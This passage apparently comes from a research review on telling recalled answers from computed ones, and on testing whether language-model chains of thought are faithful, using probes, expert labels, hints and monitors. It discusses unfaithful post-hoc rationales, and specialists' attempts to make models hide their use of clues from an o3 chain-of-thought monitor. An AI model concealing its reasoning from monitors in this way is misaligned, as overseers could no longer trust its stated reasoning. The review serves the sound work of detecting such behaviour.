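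The high scores on the original problems may partly reflect how easy they were for the model, since it might also settle early on the answer to an easy problem. The two groups of problems came from different tests, and He and colleagues chose the contaminated ones partly because the model got them right. When they applied the detector to the mathematics questions in MMLU, it classed 94.9% as seen, and the model's accuracy on these was 33 percentage points higher than on the rest. He and colleagues count this in favour of the detector, but one would expect the same difference if it recognized easy questions.

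In a controlled test, they also trained a model on a set of problems and compared how many the detector flagged before and after. The flagged share rose from 2.2% to 45.1%. This is the best evidence for LogitTrace, because the problems stayed the same and so differences between tests can't explain the rise. But the model's accuracy on these problems also rose, from 17.8% to 78.5%, so the detector could have been responding to the model's confidence in its answers. It also missed more than half of the problems, even though the model had certainly been trained on them.

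The early layers alone were not enough, either. A detector's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 68.7% when it used only the first third of Qwen2.5-7B's layers and 95.2% when it used all of them.

### A readable answer that the model doesn't use

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gives a clear example of information that can be read from a model's activations but does not affect its answer there. Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country containing a given city, without writing the country's name. At the last token of the prompt, Merin could read the country from the activations with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Yet replacing all the activations at that token with those from a question about a city in another country had no effect on the answer at any layer tested up to layer 20.

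The model was using the country at the token for the city's name. When Merin replaced only the part of the activations that represented the country at that token with the part for another country, the model gave the other country's capital in 79% of cases. Replacing an equally large random part had no effect. A probe alone would have found the country at the last token but would not have shown that the model wasn't using it there.

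A probe can also appear to read the result of a calculation when the activations contain only the numbers that go into it. Merin varied words and numbers in questions and found that each one left a trace in the activations at the end of the prompt, even a colour mentioned in an irrelevant sentence. If a probe appears to read 960 before a model has written any steps for the problem about Jack's books, the activations may contain only the 12 and the 80, and the probe may have learned to produce 960 from them.

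A probe can also miss information that the model contains. Merin compared questions that were identical except for one digit and found that the digit was present inside the model at the end of the prompt. An ordinary probe, which sees one question at a time, read the digit with at most 52% accuracy, even after training on 45,000 questions. The modest AUROCs for logical deduction are therefore weak evidence that those answers did not yet exist.

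Even if an answer can be read early and the model uses it, it may not have been retrieved from memory. It can be a guess, the result of a computation the model didn't write out, or the product of a bias, like the lean towards yes or no that Arcuschin and colleagues detected before the model began to reason.

### The closest attempt to separate memory from computation

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026; not the team behind *Recitation over Reasoning*) come closest to telling a remembered answer from a silently computed one in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B after reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards had improved its scores on MATH-500. They treated the questions that went from wrong to right as having leaked into its training data, and looked for differences inside the model between these questions and ones it seemed to solve by reasoning.

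The difference was greatest around layers 18 to 20. Yan and colleagues trained a probe at layer 19 to recognize the suspect questions and set its threshold so that it would rarely fire on others. Whenever it fired, they halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. If a correct answer then disappeared, the model had needed those neurons to produce it.

The probe fired on 79 of the 128 suspect MATH-500 questions, and weakening the signal it detected removed 19 of the model's correct answers. The probe did not fire on any of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or 100 LiveMathBench problems, which are probably too new for the model to have memorized. Together, the probe and the intervention give better evidence than either alone, because the probe shows that the signal is largely confined to questions with other signs of exposure, and the intervention shows that some correct answers depend on it.

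But the intervention never ran on the AIME 2025 problems, so the unchanged score there isn't evidence that it would have left real calculation intact. Yan and colleagues tested this better by restoring part of the weights in layers 18 to 20 to their values from before the reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on a set of suspect MATH-500 questions but stayed at 70% on a set of LiveMathBench questions.

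The main weakness is that nobody knows which questions the model had memorized. A question can go from wrong to right because the model has learned to present its answers properly, and Wu and colleagues found that this explains much of Qwen's improvement. The choice of tests is also uncertain, since Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated, while He and colleagues use it as a source of clean problems for the same model. Qwen reproduced almost none of MinervaMath's problems in the earlier completion test, which favours the view that it is clean.

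The location of the signal also counts against a simple rule that early layers mean memory. The signal is in layers 18 to 20 of 28, well past the middle. In Merin's experiments with a related model, short arithmetic answers formed even later, and the numbers in the question still affected the answer up to about layer 23. Merin notes that this is consistent with either a late calculation or a late lookup in a memorized table.

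## How accurate are the tests when the truth is known?

Yan and colleagues didn't know which questions Qwen had memorized, so they couldn't measure how often their probe was right. Tests of faithfulness have the same problem. To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need rationales that they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. But whether a rationale is faithful depends on what happened inside the model, and researchers need the test because they can't easily find that out. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore treats all existing measures of faithfulness as proxies.

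Researchers use three substitutes for knowing how a model reached its answer. They ask people to label rationales, have a model write reasons for an answer they have supplied, or add a hint to the prompt and keep the cases where the model changes its answer to match. All three concern post-hoc rationales in general, and recall is only one source of these. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also warns that expert labels and specially built tasks may not carry over to other tasks and models.

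### Labels from expert readers

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 chains of thought from four models answering questions on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each chain independently, discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, and discarded any they could not settle.

The experts could not see inside the models, so they looked for eight visible signs of unfaithfulness. Four suggest a post-hoc rationale: one-sided arguments for the chosen option, little analysis of the others, changes to earlier conclusions to fit the answer, and unsupported confidence. The other four are skipped steps, unexplained reversals, weak or irrelevant reasons, and chains of reasoning that mostly make no sense. Skipped steps were the most common sign (24%), followed by one-sided arguments (20%).

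A post-hoc rationale may show none of these signs. If a model recalls 160 as the answer to the problem about Jack's books and then writes out the correct working, the working contains no skipped steps or contradictions, so the experts would probably label the rationale faithful.

The signs can also be hard to find where the experts reported them. In one example, the model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It traced the word to a Greek word for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it never stood for anything. The experts labelled this unfaithful, saying the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the printed steps contain no obvious reversal.

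The two experts' final labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The experts had discussed the difficult cases before finalizing their labels, which would have raised the kappa.

Readers who agree with one another can still be wrong. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which steps in a chain of thought influenced later steps, and checked their answers by changing the text. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where they largely agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time. Experts may do better, but Shen and colleagues left it to future work to check whether their signs match what happens inside a model.

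### Correct answers and wrong answers

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested several detectors against a later version of these labels, which covers 1,303 rationales.

| Model's answer | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 |

Of the 340 unfaithful rationales, 69% accompany wrong answers, up from 52% in an earlier version of the data. The number of unfaithful rationales with correct answers fell from 185 to 107, even though the dataset as a whole grew. Neither percentage is therefore a reliable estimate of how often unfaithful reasoning goes with a wrong answer.

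The experts may also have judged reasoning more harshly when they knew the answer was wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured unfaithfulness without human labels, by estimating how much a model, when writing a step, relies on earlier steps that the new step's content does not require. It found only a weak or inconsistent relation between unfaithfulness and wrong answers.

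In the labelled data, simply knowing that an answer is wrong predicts an unfaithful label with an AUROC of 0.70. A detector could therefore score well by recognizing errors, without detecting anything about faithfulness. To prevent this, Angdembay and colleagues tested correct and wrong answers separately. Three of their automatic measures were:

- Step removal, which deletes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes.
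- Answer instability, which measures how much the probabilities of the options change from one step to the next.
- Unsupported steps, for which a smaller language model counts the steps that don't follow from the question and the earlier steps.

They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. It read the question, the options and the rationale, but not the correct answer, and rated how unfaithful the rationale seemed.

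| Detector | AUROC on correct answers | AUROC on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal, reversed | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Answer instability, reversed | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Unsupported steps | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Language-model judge | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The first two measures are shown reversed because they ranked the rationales backwards when used as intended. The count of unsupported steps seems to reflect mostly the length of the rationale, because the total number of steps did about as well on correct answers, while the proportion of unsupported steps did no better than chance.

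No automatic measure was clearly better than chance on wrong answers, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The judge also did worse on wrong answers than on correct ones, by an amount that depended on the subject. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.88 on algebra and from 0.72 to 0.60 on questions about common misconceptions.

Correct answers matter most for telling recall from reasoning. The judge's 0.83 on them measures how well it predicts the experts' opinion, because it read the same text as the experts and used a similar definition of unfaithfulness. If a model recalled the answer 160 and wrote faultless steps leading to it, both the judge and the experts would probably conclude that it had reasoned its way there.

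Probes seem to detect something different from what the judge detects. On Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers, a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.67, and its scores had almost no correlation with the judge's (0.05). The judge alone had an AUROC of 0.60, and combining it with the probe raised this to 0.70. This result comes from only 144 rationales by one model. On correct answers, the probe was clearly better than chance for Qwen2.5-7B but not for Llama.

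### Why step removal pointed the wrong way

The step-removal score for a rationale with T steps is

S = (1/T) Σ |p − pᵢ|

where p is the probability of the model's answer after the full rationale, and pᵢ is its probability with step i removed. A high score is supposed to indicate a faithful rationale, because the answer depends on the steps.

Suppose a model gives 160 a probability of 0.95 after both steps of the solution to Jack's problem. Without the multiplication the probability is 0.93, and without the division it is 0.91. The score is the average drop, (0.02 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.03. If the probabilities had fallen to 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the score would be 0.45.

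Used this way, the measure had an AUROC of 0.349 on the human labels, well below chance. Among correct answers, the average score was 0.23 for faithful rationales and 0.41 for unfaithful ones.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing. They suggest that a rationale written to fit an answer may be so closely tied to it that the model can't recover the answer once part of the text is removed. The first claim is convincing, because capable models can often do without written steps. The second makes most sense when the answer came from a hint that is no longer in the prompt, because the model then has only the rationale to recover it from. A model that has memorized the answer 160 could still produce it after any step is removed, and would score as low as a model that can redo the sum.

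The labels are unlikely to be the only cause of the reversal. According to Angdembay and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) also found that measures of this kind scored below chance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used no human labels, and instead built tasks in which the output shows which intermediate calculations the model must have done. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) used edited models to test whether measures score faithful explanations higher than unfaithful ones, and prominent measures often did no better than random guessing.

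### Models trained to justify a given answer

If researchers supply the answer, they know that the model had it before it wrote any reasons. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* to build a model that rationalizes. They chose three tasks that a small model could rarely do without written steps, such as counting working days between dates. They trained OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, on 5,000 examples per task. Each prompt contained the correct answer, and the model learned to write a normal solution anyway.

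To detect the rationalizing, they proposed a measure called Necessity:

Nec = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

Here p is the probability of the answer after the chain of thought, and q is its probability when the prompt tells the model not to reason. A Necessity value near 1 means the answer needed the chain, and a value near 0 means it did not. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, Necessity is 0.91.

The scale can mislead when the model is almost certain. If p is 0.99 and q is 0.90, Necessity is 0.83, even though the model would give the same answer without reasoning 90% of the time.

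As training went on, Necessity increasingly separated the rationalizing model from the original one on all three tasks. But when the researchers removed the reasoning, they left the correct answer in the rationalizing model's prompt. The model could copy that answer, so the experiment's design partly guaranteed the result. The experiment shows that Necessity can detect an answer available in the prompt, which is much easier than detecting one stored in the weights.

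A better test for recall would plant answers in the model's weights, as Wang and colleagues did, and leave them out of the prompt. The tasks would suit this test well because a small model can rarely do them without writing out its reasoning, so a correct answer without any would be good evidence of memory.

### Rationales written backwards

Developers who have many questions with good answers but no worked steps sometimes show a model each question with its answer and have it write the reasoning in between. They then train another model on the result. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how much such reasoning depends on the answer.

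They measured how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the rationale, how much the rationale helps a model predict the answer, and how much seeing the answer guides the writing. For a rationale of n tokens, the last of these is

A = (1/n) Σ [H(without the answer) − H(with the answer)]

where H is the entropy of the next token, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what comes next. If seeing the answer makes the model much surer of each word, A is high.

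An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues found that this slightly reduced the overlap in words, from 41.9 to 40.2 on their rescaled measure, but increased the answer's influence on the writing from 47.5 to 52.5. They compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and keep thinking of it. The comparison is speculative, since they did not check whether the model internally monitors for the answer it is trying to avoid. Still, the result suggests that looking for early mentions of the answer may miss some post-hoc rationales.

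Having the model write an abstract plan first, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" but no values, lowered all three measures. The answers here were whole chatbot replies, which can influence the wording of a rationale far more than a single number like 160 could.

Peng and colleagues also had two language models judge 500 rationales from each method. The judges found that rationales from a version of the planning method with extra training were the least dependent on the answer and the best able to stand on their own. But all the methods used the known answer to produce the rationales, so a rationale can seem much more independent to a judge even though it still started from the answer.

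Training on backwards rationales may also harm a model. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on standard backwards rationales, and to 44.2% with the improved planning method. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to the model learning to reason as if it already knew the answer, but the training questions also contained little AIME-style mathematics. On a test of open-ended questions, training on backwards rationales gave a score of 44.0, compared with 45.2 for forward ones. Writing the reasons backwards is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop on AIME.

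### Why instructed rationalizations did not match the labels

If the substitutes captured the same thing, a detector trained on one should work on another. Angdembay and colleagues tested this with probes. They gave seven models the correct answers to mathematics problems and asked for clear, convincing reasoning that led to them. For comparison, the models also solved problems themselves. The probes distinguished the two kinds of rationale with AUROCs of up to 0.81.

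The same probes did not detect the rationales that experts labelled unfaithful. For Llama, the average AUROC was 0.43 on wrong answers and 0.56 on correct ones, neither clearly better than chance. For Qwen, it was 0.52 on correct answers.

One likely reason is that the probes learned to recognize when a model is following an instruction to persuade. The researchers removed the instruction before measuring the activations, but it had already shaped the text. A model told to be clear and convincing will also tend to avoid skipped steps and contradictions, which are the faults the experts looked for. The subject matter and the correct answers may have contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation. The rationales that followed a hint also concerned mathematics and ended in correct answers, yet probes trained on them carried over to Llama's wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.62.

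That success was modest and inconsistent. The hint-trained probes failed on Llama's correct answers and on both kinds of answer from Qwen. When the hints came with logic questions instead, the probes carried over for Qwen but not for Llama. Some groups were also very small, with only 26 unfaithful rationales among Llama's correct answers, so the tests could easily have missed a real effect.

Angdembay and colleagues conclude that instructed rationalizations are a poor substitute for uninstructed ones. The mismatch could equally count against the human labels, because neither set is clearly the right standard for judging the other. Researchers know that the instructed model had the answer before it wrote its reasons, whereas the experts could only infer this from the text.

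### Answers supplied by a hint

Tests that use hints don't need to instruct the model to persuade, and they take their label from whether the model changes its answer. This label can be wrong, because a model may change its answer by chance. Angdembay and colleagues took problems that a model had got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched its answer without mentioning the hint. When they gave Llama these problems again without a hint, it solved 59% of them, so some of the original switches may have had nothing to do with the hint.

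METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found the same problem with multiple-choice questions. In its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 GPQA questions twice with no hint. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, reduced this source of error by always taking the model's most probable next token. They tested three small models on four multiple-choice tests, repeating each question with a hint for each option. They labelled the reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option and "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway. They left out reasoning that mentioned the hint.

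The probes could predict motivated reasoning before the model wrote anything, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82. These early probes distinguished motivated from aligned reasoning about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the chain did better than both. The comparison favours the probes, though, because they were trained on many labelled examples of the same hints, while GPT-5-nano is a small general model that received only a description of the task.

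The hint was easier to read at some points in the chain than at others. In one example with a Qwen model, a probe's accuracy at identifying the hinted option was 99% at the start, fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. Probing only the middle of a chain could miss an influence that returns just before the answer.

These probes may be of little use for detecting recall. Motivated and aligned reasoning differ in whether the hinted option matches the answer the model would otherwise have given, so a probe can succeed by detecting a conflict between the hint and that answer. There is no such conflict when a model retrieves 160 from memory and could also calculate 160.

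### How many flagged rationales are really post-hoc?

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false positives when post-hoc rationales are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test catches 80% of post-hoc rationales and wrongly flags 10% of the others. An auditor runs it on 10,000 correct answers, of which 500 (5%) have post-hoc rationales. The test flags 400 of these, but it also flags 950 of the other 9,500. Only 400 of the 1,350 flagged rationales, or about 30%, are post-hoc.

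In general, the share of flags that are right is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of all rationales that are post-hoc (the base rate), t is the share of these that the test catches, and f is the share of the others that it wrongly flags. With the same test and 10,000 answers, the result changes greatly with the base rate.

| Post-hoc rationales | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
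|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (30%) | 2,400 | 700 | 77% |
| 500 (5%) | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 990 | 7% |

The AUROC doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on how common post-hoc rationales are. Nobody knows how common they are in ordinary use. The experts labelled 14% of the rationales that accompanied correct answers as unfaithful, but they based those labels on visible faults.

A flag can still help an auditor decide what to examine. In the 5% case, it raises the chance that a rationale is post-hoc from 5% to 30%, while only about 1% of unflagged rationales are post-hoc. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, 77% of the rationales flagged by both would be post-hoc. But many of the tests share the same error. Early answering, step removal and probes for an early answer can all misclassify silent computation as recall,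 so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

### METR's argument for reading the chain anyway

METR argues that a chain of thought can be useful to an auditor even if it isn't a faithful account of everything the model did. It compares the chain to a scratchpad. If a task is too complex for the model to do without writing out steps, some of the work has to appear in the chain, where a reader can find it.

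To test this, METR collected mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept those that a model failed in all ten attempts. It then added a clue to the answer and instructed the model to use it. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as a note in a piece of software that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

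The models often left out where the answer came from when the clue was easy, but when they could not decode the clue without writing out their reasoning, they almost always showed the main decoding steps or mentioned using the clue. METR found only three plausible exceptions in 21,272 chains of thought, and was not sure that even those were real.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the chains, without seeing the clues, and judge whether the model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the chains that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those where there was no clue. At these rates, if 5% of chains used a clue, 58% of the flags would be correct. Specialists spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their use of the clues, but the disguised text was so odd that o3 could still detect it.

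METR acknowledges weaknesses in the experiment. The clues were artificial, and the instructions to use them left unusual traces in the text. The chains with and without clues also came from different problems, because METR needed hard problems for the first group and solvable ones for the second. These differences probably made detection easier. METR also expects the argument to weaken as models become able to do more without writing, as GPT-6 Astra already can.

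The argument applies least to recalled answers. The model can retrieve the answer 160 without writing any work, so nothing forces it to reveal the retrieval. METR's detector could catch even the use of easy clues because the problems were too hard for the model to write a real solution to go with the answer. The model can write a real solution to the problem about Jack's books, even if it retrieved the answer.
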